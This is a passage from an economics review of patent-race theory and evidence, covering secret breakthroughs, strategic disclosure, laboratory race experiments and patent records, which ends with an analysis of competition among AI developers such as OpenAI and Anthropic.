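A better-informed firm can do worse than its rival. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies a race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in how much they know about whether the innovation is feasible. In one equilibrium, the startup, which knows less, wins more often and expects a higher profit. If the gap in knowledge is large, every equilibrium has this outcome.

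### What a firm can infer from silence

A firm that cannot see its rival's progress still knows that the rival has not yet won. How much the firm can infer from this depends on how quickly a rival that was ahead would have finished.

In the two-stage race described earlier, the patent is worth 11, research costs 4 a year, and the hazard rate after the preparation is 1 a year. When breakthroughs were public, a firm still in the first stage quit as soon as its rival made the preliminary invention, because catching up was worth only 3.5.

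Suppose instead that breakthroughs are secret, that both firms have just finished preparing, and that one of them believes the other will never give up. After *t* years, the chance that the rival has made no breakthrough is e^(−*t*), and the chance that it has made exactly one is *t*e^(−*t*). A rival with two would already have the patent. So if no patent has appeared, the chance that the rival has completed the first stage is *t*/(1 + *t*).

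A breakthrough is worth 5.25 to the firm if its rival has not yet made one. The firm would then have an even chance of winning the 11 before the rival caught up and an even chance of ending up in a tied position worth 3.5, and it would expect to spend 2 in the meantime. The firm should keep going as long as the average value of a breakthrough is at least 4, its average cost.

| Years without a patent | Chance that the rival has completed the first stage | Average value of a breakthrough |
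|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.38 |
| 2.5 | 71% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 3.79 |

A firm that has had no success therefore quits after two and a half years, when it is 71 per cent sure that its rival has pulled ahead. It would hold out longer if the rival could quit without telling anyone, because a long silence might then mean that the rival had quit.

In some races, a firm never becomes sure enough to quit. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, gives a general rule for how the belief changes. If *p* is the chance that a silent rival has completed the first stage, and *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the rival's hazard rates before and after completing it, then

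d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*e*₀ − *pe*₁).

While no patent appears, a firm's belief *p* that its rival has made the first breakthrough rises, because the rival has had more time to make it. The belief rises more slowly than it otherwise would, because a rival that made the breakthrough long ago would probably have patented by now. If the rival's hazard rate is higher after the first breakthrough (*e*₁) than before it (*e*₀), *p* levels off at *e*₀/*e*₁. For example, if the hazard rate doubles, the firm can never be more than 50 per cent sure that it is behind.

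In Kocourek's model, firms choose their effort freely and pay no fixed cost, so none of them quits. A firm without a breakthrough works less and less as it grows more pessimistic. When it makes its first breakthrough, its effort jumps and then keeps rising until someone wins, because each firm thinks it increasingly likely that the two are level. If rivals can see each other's progress, effort changes only when one of them makes a breakthrough.

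### When to stop and claim

In the races so far, the finishing line was fixed. Hopenhayn and Squintani let each firm decide when its innovation is good enough to patent. Two firms pay a yearly research cost, and each has an innovation that gains value at random times and by random amounts. Either firm can patent at any moment, which ends the race and leaves its rival with less than the rival would have had by patenting first. Each firm sees the value of its own innovation, but knows only that its rival has not yet patented.

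Each firm has to weigh the chance of a further improvement against the cost of waiting and the risk of being too late. In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani find, a firm claims once its innovation is worth more than a threshold, *z*(*t*), which falls over time.

A falling threshold makes the rival's silence easy to interpret. The rival would have claimed if its innovation had ever been above the threshold. Since innovations never lose value and the threshold falls, a rival that is below the threshold now has always been below it, so only its current position matters. Let *F*(*t*, *y*) be the chance that *t* years of research produce an innovation worth no more than *y*. The chance that a silent rival has an innovation worth no more than *y* is then *F*(*t*, *y*)/*F*(*t*, *z*(*t*)). Over time, this distribution concentrates just below the threshold. After a very long silence, a firm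 should expect its rival's next improvement, however small, to end the race.

Suppose that improvements arrive once a year on average, that their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and that the loser gets nothing. Research costs 6 a year, and the firms discount the future at 10 per cent. Waiting then brings an expected improvement of 10 a year, or 4 after the cost of research.

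- A firm with no rival loses only interest by waiting. It stops when 0.1*z* = 4, so it holds out for an innovation worth 40.
- At the start of a race, the rival has nothing yet and would claim only if its first improvement exceeded the threshold, which has a chance of e^(−*z*/10). The firm stops when (0.1 + e^(−*z*/10))*z* = 4, or at about 6.35.
- Late in a long race, any improvement by the rival would end it. The firm stops when (0.1 + 1)*z* = 4, or at about 3.6.

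Competition thus lowers the minimum a firm will accept at the start from 40 to 6.35, even though the firm has no evidence that its rival has achieved anything. The rival's continued silence lowers this minimum further.

Secrecy nevertheless makes the firms more patient than they would be if they could see each other's progress. If both knew the state of the race, a firm that expected its rival to claim soon would want to claim first. The rival would foresee this and want to claim earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions, the firms would then stop by the time the average value of their two innovations passed the lowest threshold of the secret race. In the example, they would stop by a combined value of about 7.3, whereas in the secret race each could start out holding an innovation worth 6, a combined 12, without claiming it.

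They conjecture that the spread of industrial espionage may help explain why patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s, but they also mention more favourable patent law and more productive research as explanations.

A stronger patent can delay claims in this model. If each firm in the example could keep twice as much of an innovation's value, the late threshold would rise from 3.6 to about 6.4, because the yearly research cost would be smaller relative to the gain from another improvement. When research is cheap but turning the result into a product is expensive, a stronger patent leads to earlier claims, because it makes it worthwhile to develop modest innovations that a firm would otherwise have kept improving.

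### Ideas that need time

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) separates having an idea from developing it. Each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret. Developing the idea makes it more valuable for a while, but whoever publishes first gets all the credit. Neither researcher knows whether the other has had a breakthrough until the other publishes.

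If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate *λ*, each researcher waits the same length of time after having one, until the idea's discounted value is growing at a proportional rate of *λ*. Suppose an idea's value is proportional to the time spent on it and researchers discount the future at 10 per cent a year. After *m* years, its discounted value is growing at a rate of 1/*m* − 0.1. A researcher with no competitor would therefore wait ten years. One whose rival has breakthroughs at a rate of 0.1 a year would wait five years, and if the rival's rate were 1 a year, the wait would be about eleven months.

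A rival who always waits the same time after a breakthrough publishes at a constant rate, however long the race has lasted. So, unlike Hopenhayn and Squintani's firms, these researchers do not grow more anxious the longer a rival stays silent. If breakthroughs become more frequent over the years, though, later ideas get less time to mature.

If both researchers had an idea and both knew it, neither could safely wait at all. Bobtcheff and colleagues illustrate this pressure with Charles Darwin, who wanted to publish a complete account of natural selection. In 1858, he learned from a parcel sent by Alfred Russel Wallace that he was about to lose priority, and decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

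Whether firms claim too early or too late for society depends on which waste is larger. A firm that waits makes its rival spend more on research, a cost the first firm ignores, while a firm that claims early ends a project that might have become more valuable. In an earlier draft, Hopenhayn and Squintani associated duplicated research costs with the early stages of a race. In the published version, firms that have competed for long enough always claim sooner than a team that shared its findings and profits would.

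Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, estimated the balance for American seed breeding in the late 1980s. In their model, the best research time for society was 43 per cent longer than the industry's. Weakening patents until only two of the four competing firms could make a profit raised welfare by 46 per cent. With the number of firms held fixed, weaker patents raised it by only 5 per cent, so most of the benefit came from having fewer rivals. The estimate depends on how fast a new seed's value grows during research. They could not observe this, so they chose assumptions that matched the industry's research times and rates of return. Llambias and Murphy (2026), in *Research Races*, propose high patent fees as another way to encourage firms to keep developing.

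None of these models can produce ε-preemption, because firms choose when to claim, not whether to take part. A firm that is behind always has something to claim, so it never does better by dropping out. But firms reason from a rival's silence in the same way for both decisions. When firms can see each other's progress, a follower in the earlier races quits at once, and a firm in these races claims at once. Secrecy makes both reactions more gradual. Secrecy need not increase research spending, since it prolongs these races but may keep a cautious firm from entering one.

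### When a leader gains by revealing its lead

If a hidden lead doesn't deter rivals, the leader might want to reveal it. In Kocourek's model, firms can prove they have made a first breakthrough without revealing how. For example, a drug company could publish audited trial results without describing the drug, and a rocket company could hold a public launch.

In the earlier example from Grossman and Shapiro's race, a firm without a breakthrough worked less hard once its rival had one, and a leader sped up when its rival drew level. Revealing a breakthrough therefore slows down a rival that has none and speeds up a rival that already has one. It also puts the firm that reveals at a disadvantage, because its rival learns where it stands and, as Kocourek proves, never reveals its own success afterwards.

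Revealing is worthwhile when the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time, so it depends on how hard the research is. Kocourek measures this by what a firm with no competitor could expect to earn from the project:

- If it would earn less than about 26 per cent of the patent's value, the first firm to succeed reveals this at once.
- If it would earn more than about 35 per cent, neither firm ever reveals anything.
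- In between, each firm would prefer the other to go first. A firm that succeeds early reveals this only with some probability, and after a certain date no firm reveals a success.

The first two cutoffs were calculated numerically. In Kocourek's calculations, firms do best when they can choose whether to disclose their progress, but their expected profits differ by only about one per cent between full secrecy, full openness and voluntary disclosure. This may be because his firms can always scale down their research rather than quit. A leader has much more to gain from an announcement that makes its rival leave the race altogether.

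Gordon's unpublished paper *Publishing to Deter in R&D Competition* studies a similar race, but with only two levels of effort. Kocourek objects that news then matters only in the rare cases where it makes a firm switch levels, and that the model may have several equilibria or none.

Two other models also find that firms announce early successes and hide later ones. Bag and Dasgupta (1995), in *Strategic R and D success announcements*, assume that firms are unsure of their rival's type and of whether the project is feasible. Song and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, assume that nobody knows how difficult the first stage is and that a firm earns a reward for declaring each success. In their model, firms first disclose, then withhold, and finally quit. One possible reason for the pattern, based on Kocourek's argument, is that an early announcement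 is more likely to reach a rival that has not yet had a success.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that choose whether to disclose an interim breakthrough, which can speed up the final innovation. Very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure, as do strong prior-use rights, which let a firm go on using a technology it kept secret even if someone else later patents it.

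### Why rivals might not believe it

Any firm that plans to stay in the race wants its rival to think the firm is far ahead. If making that claim costs nothing, firms that are behind will make it too, so rivals have no reason to believe it.

Gill's (2004) *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* shows how a disclosure can still be credible. The leader has finished the first stage and must decide whether to pay for the second. The follower doesn't see that decision, and both firms can sell a product if both continue. Suppose the follower's product would cost 70 to develop and would earn 100 alone or 40 against a competitor. If the follower thinks the leader will continue with probability *q*, it expects to earn 100 − 60*q* before development costs, so it quits if *q* is above 0.5.

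Disclosing results has a small cost in Gill's model, and a leader that was about to give up would gain nothing by scaring off its rival. Only a leader that means to continue would therefore disclose, so disclosure makes the follower certain that it will face competition. But the follower can also use the disclosed results to improve its own work. In some cases, the leader abandons the project if its results are poor, discloses them if they are fairly good, and keeps them secret if they are excellent. A silent leader may therefore have given up or be well ahead.

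When competition between the final products would be fierce and development costs are moderate, the leader always continues and never discloses. The follower already expects the leader to continue, so disclosing would only help the follower catch up.

This argument works for a leader's intention to continue but not for how far it has got. A firm that is staying in the race has reason to exaggerate its progress, so it has to prove any progress it claims. Gill cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 22 per cent took at least a year to reach the market. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Gill also describes a model by Bayus and colleagues in which announcing an early launch date deters rivals, because a firm with high costs would miss the date and risk antitrust penalties. In another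 model, by Jansen, firms can reveal their costs directly. Those with low costs do so, and their rivals invest less, provided that the rivals learn little else from the disclosure.

Proving progress can also encourage rivals. As Kocourek notes, a convincing demonstration shows them that the problem can be solved, and some may have been about to give up because they doubted it. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, study this kind of signalling with patent applications. In their model, a leader chooses whether to announce a pending application to influence both the follower's research and its sales.

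### Publishing from behind

A firm that thinks it is losing can publish what it has found instead of racing on or quitting. An invention must be new to qualify for a patent, so each published result makes it harder for the leader to show that its invention is new enough. In *Publish or Perish* (2000), Parchomovsky argues that preventing a rival from winning can be worth more to a firm than trying to win, especially if the rival's patent would drive it out of the market.

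The leader's position is then less secure than in any of the earlier models. In those models, a follower could affect the leader only by doing more research, which the leader could match. Here, a follower can use research it has already done to delay the leader or deprive it of the patent.

Parchomovsky says a firm might expect to be beaten because its rivals started earlier or have better staff, because they can borrow more cheaply, or because it has put other projects first. He adds that this belief may be wrong. In a secret race, two firms could each think they are behind, and the one that publishes may have been ahead. American law at the time gave the publishing firm some protection because, as Gill notes, an inventor could still patent an invention within a year of publishing it.

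## Do people and firms that fall behind give up?

Laboratory races are the most direct test of whether a lead makes a rival drop out, because an experimenter can give one player a head start, show both players the exact gap, and record what the player behind does next. Company records rarely contain that much detail.

### Races in the laboratory

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired up 94 people for 470 races, with nearly the same rules as the model with an information lag. In each round, a player could stand still, coast (one point of knowledge for 0.2) or sprint (two points for 0.8). The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. The one rule added to the original model gave each player an extra point if both invested in the same round, as though they had learned from each other's research.

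The extra point doesn't change the gap, and the predictions are much the same as before. Level players should sprint to the end, and a player two or more points behind should quit at once. Two players who start level at zero should each spend 4.8 and make 5.2. If one starts two points ahead, that player should coast for 14 rounds and make 17.2, while the other should spend nothing.

Everyone played ten races against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. In some races the players started level, and in others one of them had a head start of two or four points. The player without the head start began at zero points in the long races and at eight in the short ones.

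About 95 per cent of the players who started ahead won the prize. But most followers kept spending when they should have stopped. The table covers rounds in which the theory predicts that the follower will spend nothing.

| Points behind | Stood still | Coasted | Sprinted | Average spending per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% | 0.28 |

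A follower two points behind spent more than twice the 0.2 a round that the theory predicts for the leader. Leaders two points ahead also overspent, sprinting 73 per cent of the time instead of coasting. Followers gave up more often as the gap grew. 65 per cent stood still when they were five points behind, and 92 per cent did when they were six behind.

These figures probably exaggerate how strongly people respond to a large gap, because quitting itself widens the gap. A player who gives up at a gap of two falls further behind in every round the leader keeps going, and so is counted again in the figures for gaps of three, four and more.

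The starting gaps avoid this problem because the experimenters chose them. For each pair, Kassab and Xie compared the two players' total earnings with the most they could have earned together. The shortfall measures how much the pair wasted by competing.

| Head start | Long race: predicted waste | Long race: actual waste | Short race: predicted waste | Short race: actual waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
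| None | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| 2 points | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 points | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

A larger head start led to less waste, although in the short races the difference between a two-point and a four-point head start could be due to chance. In theory, either head start should have eliminated the waste. Pairs that started level wasted less than predicted, which Kassab and Xie attribute to races where competition eased after one player pulled ahead.

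Their description of the sessions doesn't make clear how ties were settled. In their model, if both players reach 16 in the same round, the one with more points wins, but in describing the procedure they say only that the two players share the prize. If the software ignored surplus points, a follower two points behind could sometimes make a profit. For example, if the leader needed one more point and the follower needed three, the follower could sprint, collect the extra point, finish in the same round and receive 10 for a cost of 0.8. Some of the apparent overspending near the finish may therefore have been sensible.

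Followers were also reluctant to give up in an earlier experiment, where luck affected progress. In *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower and competition fades as the gap widens. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap grew. Level players invested more when they were closer to the finish, as predicted. But this may not have been a response to the rival, because investment generally rose with progress, for reasons Zizzo could not explain. The experiment had only 36 subjects, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between leaders and followers.

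### Why do followers keep spending?

Followers keep trying partly because they are inexperienced. In Kassab and Xie's sessions that began with short races, followers' average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.97 in the first five races to 0.59 in the last five. In the sessions that began with long races, it fell from 1.10 to 0.95. Effort fell whichever length came first, which suggests that people learn to give up, though after ten races they had not learned to do so as soon as they fell behind.

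Kassab and Xie also tested whether the extra points encouraged people to continue. Players invested more after a round in which both had received an extra point. But they received extra points only if both had invested, so the result may only show that people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next.

A third explanation is that people make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, applied this idea to races with luck, several prizes and no fixed end. In the standard theory, a small change in the parameters can determine whether firms compete at all, and whether competition lasts or one leader becomes entrenched. The subjects' behaviour varied far less between versions of the race, and in most versions one leader tended to become entrenched.

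Breitmoser and colleagues could account for this with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones and expect their rivals to do the same. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(*λ* × expected payoff). When *λ* is zero, players choose at random, and as *λ* increases, they pick the best option more reliably.

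Kassab and Xie did not fit such a model, but it would need to explain how often followers sprinted in their data. A follower who is certain to lose gets 0 from standing still, −0.2 from coasting and −0.8 from sprinting. If *λ* is 2, the model predicts that this follower will stand still 53 per cent of the time, coast 36 per cent and sprint 11 per cent. Followers four points behind did stand still 53 per cent of the time, but they sprinted about twice as often as they coasted. If they were certain to lose and only making random mistakes, they would sprint less often than they coasted at any positive value of *λ*.

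Followers who sprint must therefore either enjoy the chase or hope that the leader will fail to sprint. That hope had some basis, because leaders who were two points ahead failed to sprint in 27 per cent of rounds, and a sprinting follower would have gained ground each time. Sprinting cost 0.8 a round, so the chase was worthwhile if gaining ground was worth at least 3, when the prize was 20. Players who started behind rarely won, so chasing was probably a bad bet for most of them, though not an absurd one.

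The small stakes also made it easier to stay in a race. A sprint cost a player 20 Canadian cents, and chasing hopelessly from two points behind through a whole long race cost a dollar at most. A player who quit had to wait for the other pairs to finish before starting another race, whereas a firm that quits can move its researchers to other work, so firms would probably persist less than these players did.

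Two further experiments examine how a lead affects firms' other choices. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let players in a race based on the model of Fudenberg and colleagues choose between competing and cooperating. In theory, firms that start level cooperate at first, but break the agreement in the last stage if they will later be serious competitors in the market. A leader more than one step ahead never cooperates, because it expects to win alone. The results of 86 races supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory suggests. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which firms repeatedly improve a product. Stronger competition in the product market made level players invest more and players behind invest less.

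The best supported of the theory's main predictions is that a follower far behind makes less effort. The pattern appears with Kassab and Xie's starting gaps and is consistent with the entrenched leaders that Breitmoser and colleagues describe. Even in Zizzo's experiment, the only followers who may have invested less than the leader were those far behind.

The prediction that players try hardest when they are close also holds, but perhaps for a different reason. In Kassab and Xie's races, level players sprinted 82 per cent of the time. In a 2008 version of their paper, Breitmoser and colleagues also found that investment was highest when rivals were close, but they concluded that this had little to do with rivalry, since the quantal response model could explain it.

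In the laboratory, about four in five followers kept investing when they were two points behind, although in theory all of them should have quit immediately. Two points are an eighth of a 16-point race, a much larger lead than the one-week head start that was supposed to be enough to make a follower quit. Kassab and Xie's experiment does not test the limiting case, in which a leader sees and answers each move almost at once, because its players always learned of a move one round late.

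### Races in patent records

Outside laboratory experiments, it is hard to tell that a race took place, because a patent identifies the winner but the loser may leave no record. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found a way to identify some losers from the American patent office's records.

The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If a second firm applies for the same invention in that time, it cannot look up the first application and may believe that it is first. The examiner sees both applications and, if they overlap, rejects the later firm's duplicate claims for lack of novelty, citing the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million examiners' documents for these rejections and kept the pairs of applications filed within 18 months of each other.

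In one such pair, Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter had both developed ways of identifying cardiac events. Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent in April 2005, and Pacesetter applied eight months later. Both received patents, but the examiner refused some of Pacesetter's claims because Cardiac Pacemakers had already made them. Thompson and Kuhn checked their method by comparing the wording of paired patents, and found that the technical descriptions were much more alike than those of other patents in the same class.

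They found that 10 to 11 per cent of all patents were in races of this kind. In 2005, the share was 15.7 per cent for computers, 13 per cent for communications, 10.1 per cent for semiconductors and 4.9 per cent for biotechnology.

About two-thirds of the firms that filed second in these races still received a patent, though a narrower one. In a later presentation, Thompson and Kuhn summed this up by saying that the winner takes more, not all. The prospect of a narrower patent gives a firm that expects to finish second a reason to stay in the race, because it may still earn enough from the uncontested part of its work to cover its remaining costs. Most of the models leave this reason out.

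To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn looked at pairs filed within six months of each other. They argue that the order of filing in these pairs is close to random, since a patent lawyer's illness could reverse it. The 100 firms with the most patents each won about half of their close races, as expected by chance, but their records were even more alike than coin tosses would produce. Thompson and Kuhn suspect that firms that keep losing either invest more or drop out. These are opposite reactions to falling behind, and we can't tell from this pattern which one occurred.

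Winners were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and they did 14 per cent more of it. Thompson and Kuhn measured this by counting how often each firm's later patents cited its own earlier one. The count could partly reflect differences in how firms cite, but the wording of later patents supports the same conclusion. Winners' later work stayed closer to the original invention, while losers seemed to invent around the winner's patent.

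The effect disappeared in firms' total research spending. A large company runs many projects and wins some races and loses others. Losing one race therefore seems to make a firm shift its research to other projects rather than do less of it. In the models, each firm has a single project, so a firm that leaves the race stops doing research altogether.

These results concern what happens after a race, when the loser learns that it has lost, so they provide little evidence about how a follower acts when it knows it is behind and the race is still on. The first firm's application is secret, and the second may not know that it has a rival. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that some of the firms they count as racing were unaware of it. If a firm kept working because it saw no leader, we can't infer how it would have reacted to a visible one.

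A change in American law provides some evidence on visibility. Before about the start of 2001, the US patent office normally kept applications secret until it granted the patent. It then began publishing them after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*, found that after the change, the overlap between highly similar patents decreased and applicants were about 6 per cent less likely to abandon their applications or have them rejected. They found no decline in the total number of patents. These results are consistent with firms learning of a rival's work sooner and turning to something different. But as Hegde and colleagues point out, comparing patents before and after the law can mislead if the law also changed which inventions firms chose to patent. Less overlap also doesn't show that a firm left a race, since it may have stayed and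 claimed something slightly different.

### Disk drives, drugs and the human genome

Studies of single industries can follow the same competitors for longer. Doraszelski cites Khanna's 1995 study of high-end computers and Lerner's 1997 study of disk drives as evidence that firms sometimes work harder to catch up after falling behind. Thompson and Kuhn also cite the disk drive study to support a model by Reinganum.

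These industries differ from a race for a single patent. A disk drive maker with an inferior product can still sell it at a lower price, and it can soon compete over another generation of drives. As in Konrad and Kovenock's contests with smaller prizes along the way, the follower has a reason to keep trying even if it cannot take the lead.

Cockburn and Henderson's 1994 study of drug discovery found little sign of racing. Once they allowed for events that affected the whole industry, such as a new scientific opportunity, firms' research spending was only weakly related to what their rivals spent. If firms hardly react to each other, a rival's small lead will not make them quit or try to catch up.

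Doraszelski's best-known example is the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1998, a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome sooner, using a faster method. The public project brought its target forward to 2003 and sharply increased its pace during 1999.

Celera and the public project announced their drafts together in June 2000, and people often describe the race as a tie. Doraszelski's account, in which Celera started as the underdog and won by completing a draft in 2000, therefore overstates the company's victory. Celera also used data that the public project released as it went along, so the project's head start helped Celera too.

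In the deterministic models, the leader's threat to speed up is enough to keep a rival out. The Human Genome Project did speed up, but only after Celera had entered. Either Celera did not expect such a strong response, or it thought it could win anyway.

It is also unclear which of them was ahead. The public project had more experience and had already sequenced more of the genome, but Celera expected to finish first. If the lead is measured by how long each group still needed to finish, Celera may have been ahead from the day it announced its plans. In that case the public project was the follower, and it responded by trying to catch up. It had reasons to continue that a company in a patent race would not have, since it had public funding and wanted the sequence to be freely available.

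Doraszelski's other example is Intel's promise to catch up with Transmeta. In January 2000, Transmeta introduced Crusoe, a low-power chip that could run software written for Intel's processors. Intel promised to match Crusoe's power consumption in the first half of 2001 and to take the lead with new technology in 2002 or 2003. Such a promise is easy to make and may discourage customers from switching, so it is weaker evidence than the public project's increase in actual sequencing.

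### Races that never start

All of this industry evidence comes from races that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge that their method misses any race in which one firm drops out very early, because that firm never files an application. If every race ended as soon as one firm took a slight lead, they would have found no races. They found many, which they take as support for models in which followers continue because their accumulated knowledge remains useful.

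The finding rules out the idea that a small lead ends every race, but it does not show how often a small lead ends one. Suppose that pairs of firms consider competing for 1,000 inventions, and that in 900 cases one firm sees that it is slightly behind and never starts. In the other 100, both firms carry on and apply for patents. The patent office's records would then contain 100 races that lasted to the end and 900 ordinary patents with a single applicant. Those 900 patents would look the same if no second firm had ever considered competing.

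Thompson and Kuhn say that nobody has observed ε-preemption in the real world. But successful preemption would be almost impossible to observe with their method, because it looks the same as a firm working alone on something that interests nobody else. The finding that filing order is nearly random has a similar limitation, since it covers only firms that finished within six months of each other and so excludes followers that gave up partway.

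Races are least common in biotechnology, where patents are thought to give strong protection, and most common in computers, where they give less. Thompson and Kuhn suggest that a firm with a good chance of losing may not enter if the winner's patent would stop it from continuing its work. Preemption would produce this pattern, since a lead should deter rivals most where second place is worth least. But they also suggest that biotechnology may have fewer direct competitors, or that computer patents may cover smaller advances, which would make it easier for two firms to claim the same one. Patent records alone cannot show which explanation is right, because they leave out firms that considered a project and decided against it.

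## Do the conditions for the result hold among AI developers?

AI development is easier to follow than most patent races because the main firms are well known and the race is still going on. Outsiders can see which firms fell behind and whether they then quit.

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, an ongoing contest in which several firms can succeed at once. Some may also be racing for a single decisive breakthrough. One candidate is AI that can do AI research without human help, because the first firm to have it might improve its models too fast for anyone to catch up. The conditions for ε-preemption could fail in the competition for customers and still hold in the race for a breakthrough.

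### Where is the finishing line?

A deterministic race ends at a known point, but the market for AI models doesn't. The nearest equivalent is a benchmark, a standard test on which firms compare their models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 per cent without cheating. Companies have since stopped reporting their scores, and no firm won the market by getting near that ceiling first.

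Newer tests have a similar problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the abilities that matter most for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Automated AI research would be a more natural finishing line, but nobody knows how far away it is. The best public measure of progress towards it may be pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage.

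OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Suppose a rival had worked out in 2025 that OpenAI needed a further fall of 0.05 to reach some goal. This would have taken more than two years at the old rate, but takes less than four months at the new one.

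ε-preemption can occur even when the date of a discovery is uncertain. In Proposition 1, nobody knows when the discovery will come, but both firms know exactly how each year of research raises the chance of making it. AI developers don't know this even about their own research.

### Is there only one winner, and is there room for two?

Customers still buy the second-best model. Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. So a firm with strong rivals covered its running costs, including research, for at least one quarter. One profitable quarter is weak evidence that the market has room for two firms, but the condition that it has room for only one clearly can't be assumed.

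Firms also earn the revenue while the research continues. Like the smaller prizes in Konrad and Kovenock's contests, this revenue gives a firm a reason to keep working even if it expects to finish second.

A decisive breakthrough would have one winner only if the leader's advantage helped it get further ahead. Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that the speedup was not yet a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version and calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

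The effect of such a gain on a lead depends on which firms have it. Suppose one firm is three months ahead, and AI then doubles its speed but not its rival's. After a year, the leader has done two years' work at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap has grown from three months' work to fifteen. If AI doubles the speed of both firms, the gap stays at three months' work, which the follower can now do in six weeks. Such a breakthrough has a single winner only if the leader can keep its research tools to itself for long enough.

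It is even harder to say whether two firms could both find it worthwhile to race for that breakthrough, because nobody can reliably estimate the prize's value. A large enough prize keeps two nearly level firms in the race, so a firm that expects an enormous prize should be less willing to quit when it is slightly behind, unless the cost of racing rises with the prize.

### Has the lead changed hands?

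ε-preemption requires a leader that can stay ahead. In December 2026, Anthropic published scores for its own models and OpenAI's on an internal index that combines many tests. The table gives the scores of some released models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 127 |
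| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.5 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 140.5 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 149 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 176.4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 179.4 |

On these figures, OpenAI was well ahead in spring 2025, and Anthropic was slightly ahead in November 2026. The comparison favours Anthropic because it tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public could use them. OpenAI's lead in 2025 is therefore secure, but Anthropic's three-point lead in 2026 might disappear in a fairer test.

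Three points is also a small margin for an index of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses the public index on which Anthropic based its own, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154 with an uncertainty range about seven points wide. A developer that applied the theory strictly would therefore have to decide whether to quit without knowing whether it was the follower.

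The scores also show how a firm could overtake a rival without catching up in pretraining, by being better at a later stage. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

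OpenAI did not keep its advantage. Three successive Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Deng and colleagues' contests suggest that a lead discourages rivals only if they expect it to last. Among AI developers, an advantage in technique seems to last months rather than years.

Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If he is right, a firm that is behind today has a good reason to wait for the next breakthrough.

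### Who has stayed and who has left?

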